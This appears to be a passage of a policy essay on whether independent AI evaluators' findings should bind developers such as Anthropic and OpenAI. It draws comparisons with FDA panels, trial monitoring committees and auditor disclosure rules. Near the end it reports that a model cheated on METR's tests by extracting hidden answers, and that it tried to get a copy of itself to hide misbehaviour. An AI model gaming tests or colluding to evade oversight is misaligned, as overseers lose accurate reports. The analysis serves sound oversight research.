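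Anthropic's redactions made the result hard for others to check. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that one of Anthropic's models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that allowing for this would cut the speed-up to about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores weren't the main reason for METR's conclusion, only the main part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Shlegeris may be right, but Ord can't respond to evidence he isn't allowed to see. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist who expected to cast doubt on the finding, partly checked it with public data and was convinced.

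Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap and so worsen the risks METR is worried about. This is a serious argument against full publication, but a weaker one against showing the evidence in confidence to a second evaluator or a government, since neither would be racing to copy Anthropic's methods.

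### What changed after the November review

Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's review, but the timing doesn't show that METR changed the company's mind, because Anthropic's own statements had already been moving in that direction. In an earlier version of the prospectus, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On the day of the review, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. METR and Anthropic were also looking at the same data, as an FDA panel and the agency's reviewers do.

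METR's finding probably made it harder for Anthropic to leave its August conclusion standing, because investors and journalists could now compare the two. But METR had no say in what happened next. Rodriguez noted that Anthropic at first announced no consequences and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

Amodei later said Anthropic had slowed the development of new models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* describes a six-week delay that runs until January, when Anthropic will review its progress and extend the delay if it isn't satisfied. The company has also moved dozens of employees to safety work, and more than 100 will follow. Amodei said no known or suspected incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself whether it has made enough progress to end it.

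### What governments have added

On 29 September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary measures. One of them is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force and doesn't say how the reviews should work. A company could hire an evaluator, reject everything it found and still keep its promise, so findings under the accord are advisory.

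Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators will have little bargaining power until the law requires outside evaluations and specifies how extensive they must be. NPR reported that no such law existed yet, and that the EU's AI Act recommends but does not require outside evaluators.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to having independent evaluators test their riskiest models. There are exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for a developer that has searched and found no qualified evaluator. Developers include the results in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The developer still decides whether the risk is acceptable, so the evaluators' findings are advisory, but it can no longer withhold unfavorable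 results from the AI Office.

The AI Act contains the nearest equivalent to an FDA advisory committee. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, and under Article 93 it can require safeguards or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

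The alert is advisory, since the Commission need not act on it, and the model stays on sale in the meantime. Only the order at the end is binding. But the Commission doesn't sell the model, so this procedure is much more like the FDA's than anything the developers have set up for themselves. In the hypothetical biological-weapons case, the procedure's weak point would be getting the evaluator's results to the panel. If the evaluator's contract forbids it to share the details of the trial, the panel may never learn enough to issue an alert.

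California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, does not require an outside audit, but it does require large developers to publish a safety framework, describe in it how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and comply with it. Each violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. If a developer's framework said that an evaluator's finding takes effect unless the board overrides it, the state's attorney general could enforce that commitment. The developer could later remove the commitment, provided that it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

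## Why a developer overriding its evaluator differs from an agency overriding its panel

An FDA panel's vote and an evaluator's finding about a model are both advisory, so on paper the FDA and a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI are equally free to reject them. The best reason to trust the agency more with that freedom is that the developer gains from one of the two answers. Other differences also matter, though some are smaller than they look.

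### The argument from interest

The full argument runs as follows.

1. An agency has a public mandate. Congress gave the FDA the job of deciding which drugs Americans can buy, but nobody gave developers the job of deciding how much risk the public should bear.
2. An agency weighs matters outside its experts' remit, so it can accept their answer and still decide against their advice.
3. An agency doesn't profit from its decision. A developer earns money and protects its lead by continuing.
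4. An agency judges evidence about someone else's product. A developer produces the evidence about its own model and controls what the evaluator sees.
5. A developer chooses its evaluator and may pay it.
6. Courts and legislators can review an agency's override, while a developer's override faces almost no review.

It follows that the same formal power to override gives the public weaker assurance when a developer holds it.

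A developer's override can give outsiders less assurance that it was correct than an agency's, even when the developer knows its models better. Suppose an evaluator reports 100 times that a model has crossed a threshold, and is wrong 20 times. A disinterested agency catches 16 of the 20 errors and mistakenly rejects 8 of the 80 sound findings, so two-thirds of its 24 overrides are correct. The developer catches all 20 errors, but it also convinces itself that 40 sound findings are wrong because accepting them would be expensive. Only a third of its 60 overrides are correct.

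These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a developer's expertise doesn't cancel out its interest in the outcome. Even if the developer caught every error, it could reject at most 10 sound findings and still match the agency's record.

### How disinterested the FDA is

The FDA keeps a company's application fee whether it approves the drug or refuses it, whereas a developer that accepts an unwelcome finding about a model loses revenue from that model. The FDA still has a financial reason to keep companies content. A company pays more than $4 million to submit a typical new drug with clinical data, and industry fees cover well over half the cost of the agency's drug programme. Congress renews these fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated performance targets with the industry.

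Political pressure is a more serious objection, as the FDA's reversals under new leaders in 2026 suggest. An agency head who wants to keep the job can have a strong personal stake in a ruling. Still, agencies face pressure from several sides, since companies and patients want approvals while legislators punish scandals. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, when the FDA disagreed with a panel about a new product, the FDA was usually the stricter of the two, which is evidence against the idea that it simply does what the industry wants.

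Choosing and paying the experts doesn't distinguish a developer from the FDA, which appoints its own panels and treats voting members as temporary government employees. Control over appointments is dangerous when the person appointing wants a particular answer, as the history of the EPA's committee suggests. The developer's control over appointments therefore adds little to the argument unless its interest in the result is already a problem.

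An agency's wider remit does not always justify an override. When the FDA approved camizestrant, it disagreed with its panel on a question within the panel's expertise. Developers also have legitimate concerns outside the evaluator's remit, such as what rivals will do. Those concerns are relevant to how a developer should respond when a model crosses a threshold, but they do not justify denying that the model has crossed it.

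An FDA approval has to meet a legal standard, so a court can rule that it didn't, although review of agencies is slow and often doesn't change the decision, as with the congressional investigation of aducanumab. A developer that rejects an advisory finding usually breaks no rule, so a court has no legal standard to judge the decision against.

### What developers know, risk and give up

Developers can reply that they understand their models better than any outside evaluator does. The recent record partly supports them. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team hadn't expected AI to be speeding up Anthropic's research substantially, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in its published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

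An outsider benefits from that knowledge only if the developer shares it candidly. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions on safety grounds, but in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced he also called the material commercially sensitive. Both reasons may be sincere, but readers can't tell which one explains each redaction. Drug companies keep secrets too, but they must show the FDA their trial data, and the agency can inspect their factories and trial sites.

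A second reply is that a disaster would ruin the developer, so its interest already favours caution. This is partly true, but the developer can't lose more than it is worth, even if the world would lose far more. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion would lose $1 billion by delaying a model, and launching immediately might cause a disaster costing the world $10 trillion. On financial grounds, the developer should launch if the chance of disaster is below one in 1,000. If the delay would also cost the public $1 billion, the public should want a launch only if the chance is below one in 10,000, a tenth of the risk the developer would accept. Executives who fear for their families or care about the danger will be more careful than this calculation implies.

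Developers have also held back at their own expense. When Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic's conduct over a draft federal AI bill, Amodei listed costly choices the company had made, including delaying the Mythos model, filtering biology requests aggressively, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Calvin's criticisms included the company's withdrawal of its broader promise to pause, and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses internally.

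Amodei's examples are evidence against the idea that money decides everything at Anthropic. But in none of them did the company disagree with an evaluator and comply anyway, so they don't show how it would treat an outside finding it believed was wrong. The six-week slowdown it announced after METR's November review doesn't show this either, because McCandlish had agreed with many of METR's conclusions.

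### If the drug company received the vote

A thought experiment can help isolate the effect of who makes the final decision. The FDA's panel, its evidence and its vote stay the same, but the result goes to the drug company, which decides whether to sell the drug.

If the panel had reported its aducanumab votes in November 2020 to Biogen's board instead of the FDA, the board could have written almost the same letter that Dunn wrote for the agency, and the reasoning would have been no better or worse. But Biogen had billions of dollars in sales at stake, so few readers would have taken its letter as evidence that the panel had been too strict.

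Overrides would also lean more towards risk if developers made the final decision. In Daval and colleagues' figures for new drugs one year after the vote, only 8 of the FDA's 30 departures from the panel's vote were towards risk. Every company in the sample had asked to sell its drug. If all of them had gone ahead regardless of the vote, they would have matched it 69% of the time, compared with 86% for the FDA, and all 66 departures would have been towards risk. This is the worst case, because some companies would surely have held back after a negative vote.

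One could object that the swap removes the FDA's public mandate and legal review along with its disinterest, so it can't show which of them matters. The hospitals and insurers that turned down aducanumab allow a better comparison. The hospitals had no mandate from Congress to judge medicines, and courts don't routinely review their lists of approved drugs, but their refusals are informative because they gained little from them. The insurers had no more public authority than the hospitals, but refusing saved them a lot of money, so their refusals deserve more suspicion. This difference comes from the insurers' financial interest, not from a mandate or legal review.

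### Trial sponsors and their monitoring committees

Drug companies receive expert advice directly while a trial is running. A data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians, examines the results as they accumulate and can recommend that the company continue, change or stop the trial. The company usually appoints and pays the members, and it may reject their advice. Formally, this arrangement is very similar to an AI developer's relationship with an advisory evaluator.

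Sponsors nevertheless sometimes follow advice that costs them a lot of money. By December 2006 Pfizer had spent roughly $800 million on torcetrapib, a heart drug that it hoped would replace its best-selling product. The monitoring committee for a trial of about 15,000 people found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer abandoned the drug almost immediately.

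The committee's advice was not binding, but Pfizer had little to gain by refusing it. Doctors could have withdrawn their patients, ethics boards could have revoked their consent to the trial, and the FDA could have ordered a halt. Even if Pfizer had finished the trial, it would have needed the FDA's approval to sell a drug that appeared to kill people.

In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79% effective in a large US trial. The trial's monitoring board, which had seen later data, complained to both AstraZeneca and the US government's infectious disease institute that the company seemed to have used outdated results. The institute made the complaint public within a day, and two days later AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%. The board got this small correction quickly because it could complain to the institute as well as the company.

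Monitoring committees have another advantage over AI evaluators. The sponsor normally can't see how treated patients are doing compared with the control group until the trial ends, so it can't select which results to pass on. An AI developer runs its own tests and sees the scores before deciding what to show its evaluator.

### Companies that dismiss their auditors

A company also pays the firm that audits its accounts, and can replace it. US law accepts that conflict but makes the replacement public. Under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, a listed company must tell investors within four business days that its auditor has resigned or that it has dismissed the auditor. It must also disclose:

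- any adverse or qualified opinion the auditor gave in the past two years;
- any disagreement in that period, or since, that was serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned it in its report if the two hadn't resolved it;
- any warning from the auditor that it could no longer rely on what management told it;
- whether the company has allowed the old auditor to answer its successor's questions about a disagreement.

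The former auditor then writes a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company has to publish the letter. If the company consulted the new firm about the disputed issue before hiring it, investors learn that too. That rule targets opinion shopping, in which a company looks for an auditor who will accept its preferred answer.

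These filings can hurt a company. Ernst & Young resigned from Super Micro Computer, a server maker, in October 2024 after deciding it could no longer rely on management's representations. Super Micro's shares fell by about a third on the day it disclosed the resignation. A committee set up by the company later reported no evidence of misconduct, and a new auditor accepted the accounts but criticised the company's internal controls. Investors may have overreacted, but they had a warning, and Super Micro had to find another firm willing to sign its accounts.

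The rule requires a company to disclose a disagreement with its auditor but not its reason for dismissing the auditor, so a company that expects trouble next year can switch auditors without saying so. Disclosure works as well as it does largely because a listed company must be audited. Congress also requires a committee of independent directors to hire and oversee the auditor, and bars the auditor from selling the company most kinds of consulting work.

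In both cases, a decision-maker with a stake in the outcome formally controls its experts but later needs approval from someone else, either the FDA or a new auditor. An AI developer in the United States can reject its evaluator's finding, replace the evaluator and launch the model without a comparable approval. Conflict of interest is therefore a stronger argument against overrides by a developer that needs no such approval than against overrides by decision-makers with a stake in general.

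### Who pays the evaluator

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September. They want evaluators to be free of ownership or control by AI companies, to have no other significant business with them, and to take no payment that depends on their findings. They want developers to embed several evaluator organisations and let them report where they disagree. They also ask that evaluators have direct communication with company boards, access like that of senior staff, and protection from retaliation, including funding that would continue after an unflattering report.

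Some signatories work for evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, and would benefit from more work on these terms. Most of the conditions are still sensible. But they don't specify who should choose the evaluator or require a developer to act on a finding or respond to it, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still have no influence on a launch.

On the same day, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each partner expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources". Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet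 exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

Accenture fails the Forum's test of having no other significant business with the developer. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group in December 2025, when Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude. Stanciuc notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

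The direct payment may be the smaller problem. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so it could lose the evaluation contract more easily than a small nonprofit could lose its main customer. But Accenture also sells its clients help with using Claude, and a public finding that Claude was dangerous would damage that business no matter who paid for the evaluation. In October, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic listed independence among its four requirements for evaluators, meaning no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Pooled funding would solve the problem of direct payment, but Accenture would still have its other business with Anthropic.

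METR is in a much better financial position. CNBC (2026) reports that METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR*, and it refuses money from AI companies and their employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR uses its free access to the companies' models for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

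Critics worry about less direct ties. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Some of METR's employees used to work at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and some of its donors have connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good. An essay on the movement's online forum, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, raises the possibility that personal giving by Anthropic's employees could become the main source of funding for organisations meant to oversee the company. METR's rule blocks direct gifts of this kind, but it might not catch money that came through a foundation Anthropic employees also supported.

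SE Gyges asks in the title of an essay, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* In November, METR publicly disputed Anthropic's conclusion about its own threshold while the company was preparing to sell shares, when a friendly evaluator would have had every reason to keep quiet. That is better evidence of independence than a list of donors. METR can therefore check what Anthropic claims about its models, but not what Anthropic does with them, and it works inside the company only as long as Anthropic wants it there.

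Governments could loosen that dependence by licensing evaluators. The policy nonprofit Fathom proposes licensing independent organisations to verify that developers meet set safety criteria. CNBC reports that California's governor has signed one bill creating such a framework and another creating a register of AI auditors. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, fears that without government oversight evaluators will start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. It would help if evaluators could lose their licences for careless work. But if developers can still choose among the licensed firms, they can shop for a lenient one, as companies once did with auditors.

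### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

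OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which had been his job. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents are thinking. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

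OpenAI's research leaders replied that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, along with a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They also denied that the company has ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, reported that the researchers had allegedly given confidential information to an outside safety group.

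Outsiders can't tell who is right because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, though it may have good legal reasons not to. If the researchers did leak secrets, any company would have been entitled to act. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but so far that hasn't visibly happened. On 22 October, METR published the results of its work on OpenAI's monitoring system, and OpenAI says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors.

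Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they can still weaken later evaluations. Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't know which conversations are safe, and the easiest response is to tell an evaluator as little as possible. This is less of a problem for an FDA panel, because most of what it needs is in trial data that the company must hand over.

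The Forum's letter would protect evaluators from retaliation but not the employees who speak to them. California's 2025 law protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate, but it doesn't protect conversations with an outside evaluator.

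## Errors and incentives under advisory, presumptive and binding findings

Outsiders often can't tell whether a developer that overrides its evaluator is protecting its revenue or has better evidence. An example with invented numbers shows which mistakes each kind of finding allows and how serious they are.

### The same finding in two cases

Suppose an evaluator tests whether an AI model has crossed a capability threshold. If it has and the developer continues anyway, society loses 1,000 units. If the developer pauses, society loses 20 units whether or not the model has crossed. Society should therefore want a pause when p, the probability that the model has crossed, is above 2%, because 1,000p is then greater than 20.

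The developer bears only a tenth of the damage, or 100 units, and a pause costs it 30. A pause costs the developer more than it costs society because some of its customers go to rivals, and the rivals' gain offsets part of the loss to society. The developer prefers to pause only when 100p is greater than 30, or when p is above 30%. When p is between 2% and 30%, a pause is better for society but worse for the developer.

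Before the test, everyone puts the probability that a model has crossed the capability threshold at 5%. The test flags 90% of models that have crossed and clears 80% of those that haven't. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 have crossed and the test flags 45 of them, but it also flags 190 of the other 950. A flagged model therefore has a 45 in 235 chance of having crossed, or about 19%.

In the first case, the developer knows nothing more than this. It expects to lose 19 units by continuing and 30 by pausing, so it overrides the finding, although society expects to lose 191 units as a result. In the second case, the developer also has sound evidence that the evaluator hasn't seen, for example that the test questions had leaked into the model's training data. This evidence lowers the probability to 1%, which makes continuing the better choice for society too.

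The table gives society's expected loss in each case, leaving out any cost of the override procedure itself.

| Force of the finding | First case (19%) | Second case (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Developer continues: 191 | Developer continues: 10 |
| Binding | Developer pauses: 20 | Developer pauses: 20 |
| Presumptive, if an override costs the developer 20 | Developer pauses: 20 | Developer continues: 10 |

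Advisory findings lead to one wrong launch, and binding findings lead to one wrong pause. Society loses 171 units more from the wrong launch than it would have from a pause, but only 10 more from the wrong pause than it would have from continuing. Advisory findings would do better overall only if cases like the wrong pause were more than 17 times as common as cases like the wrong launch. Flagged models would then have crossed the threshold less than 2% of the time on average, rather than 19%, so the test would have to be much worse than everyone assumed.

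When the developer has no evidence of its own, an advisory finding doesn't affect its decision. It would have continued at 5% without the finding, and still continues at 19% with it. Society loses an average of 50 units per model, compared with 9.7 if findings are binding. Even pausing every model without testing it would reduce the average loss to 20 units.

### What an override has to cost

A presumptive finding places a burden on a developer that overrides it. In the first case the developer gains about 11 units by overriding (30 − 19), and in the second it gains 29 (30 − 1). Any burden between 11 and 29 units deters the bad override and permits the good one. This works even if nobody outside the company sees its evidence, because a developer with good evidence expects less damage and will accept a larger burden to continue.

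The ideal cost of overriding is 28 units, which is near the top of the range and almost as much as pausing costs the developer. At that cost, the developer overrides exactly when the probability is below 2%, as society would want.

Competition changes the penalty needed. Suppose a close rival would take so many customers during a pause that the developer's loss rises from 30 to 60. Society's loss stays at 20, because the rival gains the extra sales that the developer loses. The developer now gains about 41 units by overriding in the first case and 59 in the second, so the penalty must lie between those figures to deter only the first override. This range doesn't overlap with the old one. A fine of 20 units, which worked before, now permits both overrides and makes the finding advisory in practice. A fine of 50 would work while the rival is close, but if the rival fell behind, the same fine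 would block both overrides and make the finding binding in effect.

A contract could raise the fine with the developer's expected loss, but the developer knows that loss best and has a reason to understate it. A fine that depends on the evidence is more robust, though someone other than the developer has to judge the evidence. If the fine for an override is 5 units with sound evidence and 50 without, the developer makes the right choice in both cases, with or without the close rival.

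It also matters whether anyone receives what the developer loses by overriding. In the second case the override saves society only 10 units. If the developer pays a fine, society loses nothing, because somebody else gets the money. But if the penalty is delay or staff time, any amount large enough to deter the first override (11 units) is more than the second one saves, so a binding finding would have been slightly better.

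Anthropic's argument against pausing alone can also apply when a rival is close. Suppose the rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, so a pause would prevent only a tenth of the damage. Society should then want a pause only above 20%, and at 19% the developer is right to continue. How much damage a pause would prevent depends on the rival's plans and safeguards, which an evaluator of a single model can't measure.

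### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their theory, a superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she knows much less than he does and their aims are reasonably close, she accepts his proposal for fear of choosing something worse. The European Commission's near-automatic adoption of scientific opinions on medicines fits this description. An AI developer usually knows its own model too well to defer for this reason, so when a finding is advisory, the developer has real as well as formal authority.

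The theory also covers what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, in which the subordinate can act without approval but the superior can reverse him later at some loss to herself. Her gain from reversing him is sometimes small and sometimes large. If the loss lies between the two, she intervenes only when a lot is at stake.

A presumptive finding has the same structure, with gains of 11 and 29. But Aghion and Tirole ask what is best for the superior, so a large gain for her is a good reason to intervene. Here the standard is what is best for society, and the developer's gain is a useful guide only when it reflects evidence about the model. A close rival increases that gain without making the model safer.

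The ease of overruling also affects how hard the subordinate works. In the basic version of the theory, he gathers information until his marginal disutility of effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is his benefit from getting his preferred project and E is the probability that the superior learns enough to decide for herself. As E rises, he does less. An evaluator that expects the developer to overrule its findings has less reason to spend months on a difficult test. METR's 11 weeks on Anthropic's data show that the effect isn't overwhelming, because an evaluator can also care about what the public learns.

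In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) asks when a principal should hand a decision to a better-informed agent instead of keeping it and asking for advice. He finds that handing it over is better unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, explain that an agent who can only advise distorts what he reports, and the lost information can do more harm than a slightly biased decision would.

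If the public is the principal, this is an argument for leaving the decision to the developer, which knows the most. But the argument depends on the developer's interests being close to the public's, and in the example the developer tolerates fifteen times as much risk as society does. Dessein also identifies cases in which the principal should delegate to an intermediary. An outside evaluator with binding power could be such an intermediary, because it knows less than the developer but its interests are closer to the public's.

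A binding finding against a launch is in effect a veto, and Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* argues that a veto is better even when the conflict is mild, provided that the threat of it makes the agent drop poor proposals he would otherwise have carried out and that such proposals are likely enough. A developer that expected a binding finding might decide not to build its riskiest model.

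Dessein's result is also less secure for a yes-or-no decision such as whether to pause. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) finds that, for such decisions, taking advice and delegating to the adviser lead to the same outcome if the decision-maker has no information of her own and the adviser's bias is small. If she has information, taking advice is better. However, the theory assumes that the adviser is biased and the decision-maker isn't, whereas when an AI developer decides, the bias is mainly the developer's. The result therefore supports advice to a well-informed public authority more than advice to the developer.

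### How the force of a finding changes the finding

The example so far assumes that the evaluator would report the same finding regardless of its consequences. But an evaluator whose positive finding automatically stops a launch can expect lawyers, angry customers and heavy blame for a false alarm. It may therefore demand stronger evidence before concluding that a model has crossed the threshold, and otherwise give a hedged conclusion that triggers nothing.

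Suppose the evaluator becomes so reluctant to flag models that it flags only 50% of those that have crossed the threshold, but clears 95% of those that haven't. A flagged model then has a 34% chance of having crossed. A cleared model has a 2.7% chance, which is above society's limit, so the public can no longer rely on a clearance. With binding findings, society's average loss rises from 9.7 units to 26, which is worse than pausing every model untested.

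The same cautious evaluator would be much more useful as an adviser. At 34% the developer wants to pause in its own interest, so society's loss is again 26 units, compared with 50 when an adviser raises the alarm more freely. An evaluator that can only persuade should therefore warn only when the evidence is strong, while one with binding power should warn on weaker evidence. A contract that changes the force of findings without changing the standard of evidence can increase society's loss.

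Making findings binding also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to the developer. In the original example, replacing the evaluator with one that never flags anything would save the developer an average of 2.5 units per model if findings are binding, or 9.6 if the developer also has the close rival. If findings are advisory, the replacement would spare the developer embarrassment but save it nothing else.

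There is good evidence that evaluators can respond to such pressure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although true emissions were typically higher. When the researchers changed the market to give auditors a reason to report accurately, false reports of compliance fell sharply, and the plants then polluted less.

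The Gujarat auditors measured physical emissions against a numerical limit, and many still skewed their results. An AI evaluator has more room for judgement and could be lenient without falsifying anything. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) warns that evaluators may be lenient when they depend on developers for revenue, and compares them with the credit-rating agencies that issuers paid before the 2008 financial crisis. Its simulations don't settle how much harm this dependence does. The version that uses language models as participants had only two matched pairs of runs, and the results contradicted one of the paper's hypotheses.

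A developer that can't choose its evaluator can still choose what evidence to show it. Aghion and Tirole predict that a subordinate will withhold information from a superior who could use it to overrule him, if their interests differ enough. A developer subject to binding findings is in the subordinate's position, so it would have a reason to hide damaging evidence, but also a strong reason to share favourable evidence. In the second case, it would probably show the evaluator the leaked test questions before the finding, which would prevent the mistaken pause. If findings were advisory, the developer would have less reason either to hide damaging evidence or to share favourable evidence.

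An evaluator that depends on the developer's summaries gains little from formal power. The economists Deimen and Szalay analyse an organisation in which one division honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them. The other division takes the advice at face value, and the informed division gets its way regardless of who has formal authority. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. Control over timing alone can weaken an evaluator's scrutiny. Aghion and Tirole find that a superior checks a proposal less thoroughly when the decision is urgent.

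In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory experiment, one participant knew which project would pay best and advised another, who could also delegate the choice. Advisers almost always told the truth when both wanted the same project but distorted their messages when their interests conflicted. If developers behave similarly, they will be candid about most tests and least reliable on the few that could stop a launch. As a partial remedy, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests giving evaluators enough non-public information to check the safety results a company reports.

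### The case for advice only

The best argument for keeping findings advisory is that evaluators can't yet measure dangerous abilities well enough to attach automatic consequences to the results. METR ran into this problem when it tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI introduced as its flagship model in July 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

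The model often cheated. In one software task it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, and in others it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating in this model than in any public model it had previously tested with the same setup. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored the cheating attempts.

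| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It had been able to give a range of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model.

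If a contract had required OpenAI to pause any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, the standard scoring method would have let GPT-5.6 Sol through, and either of the other two would have stopped it. There are reasonable arguments for each method. A model that cheats hasn't shown it can do the task, but finding and exploiting a hidden flaw also takes skill. With a launch at stake, OpenAI would have had good reason to dispute the scoring, and METR would have had to pick one number. Because nothing depended on the result, METR could publish all three numbers and admit that it didn't trust them.

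METR still reached a conclusion using other evidence. Benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI suggested that the model wasn't far beyond its competitors, so METR didn't believe that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI went further in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), ruling that the model didn't reach the lower High threshold either.

METR may also have learned more because its findings were advisory. OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents. It would worry more if a future model showed far fewer, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. A rule that triggered a pause after a set number of incidents would discourage companies from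 reporting them and could reward training that hides the problem.

METR supports trying out evaluations without the extra friction of formal oversight. Evaluators can then change their methods from one model to the next, and developers can give them access without risking a launch each time. But METR still wasn't independent, because it worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR didn't change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review, but it warned the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

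Poor measurement isn't a reason to continue, either. In the numerical example, if the probability of a crossing is 5%, society should want a pause even if nobody has run a test. Poor measurement is a stronger argument against binding findings when a crossing is unlikely to begin with. If the initial probability is 0.5%, a positive result on the original test raises it to 2.2%, barely enough to justify a pause. If the test actually clears only 50% of the models that haven't crossed, instead of 80%, a positive result raises the probability to only 0.9%, and a binding finding would force a mistaken pause. Evaluators can't easily tell which error rate is right, because they have few undisputed crossings to check their tests against.

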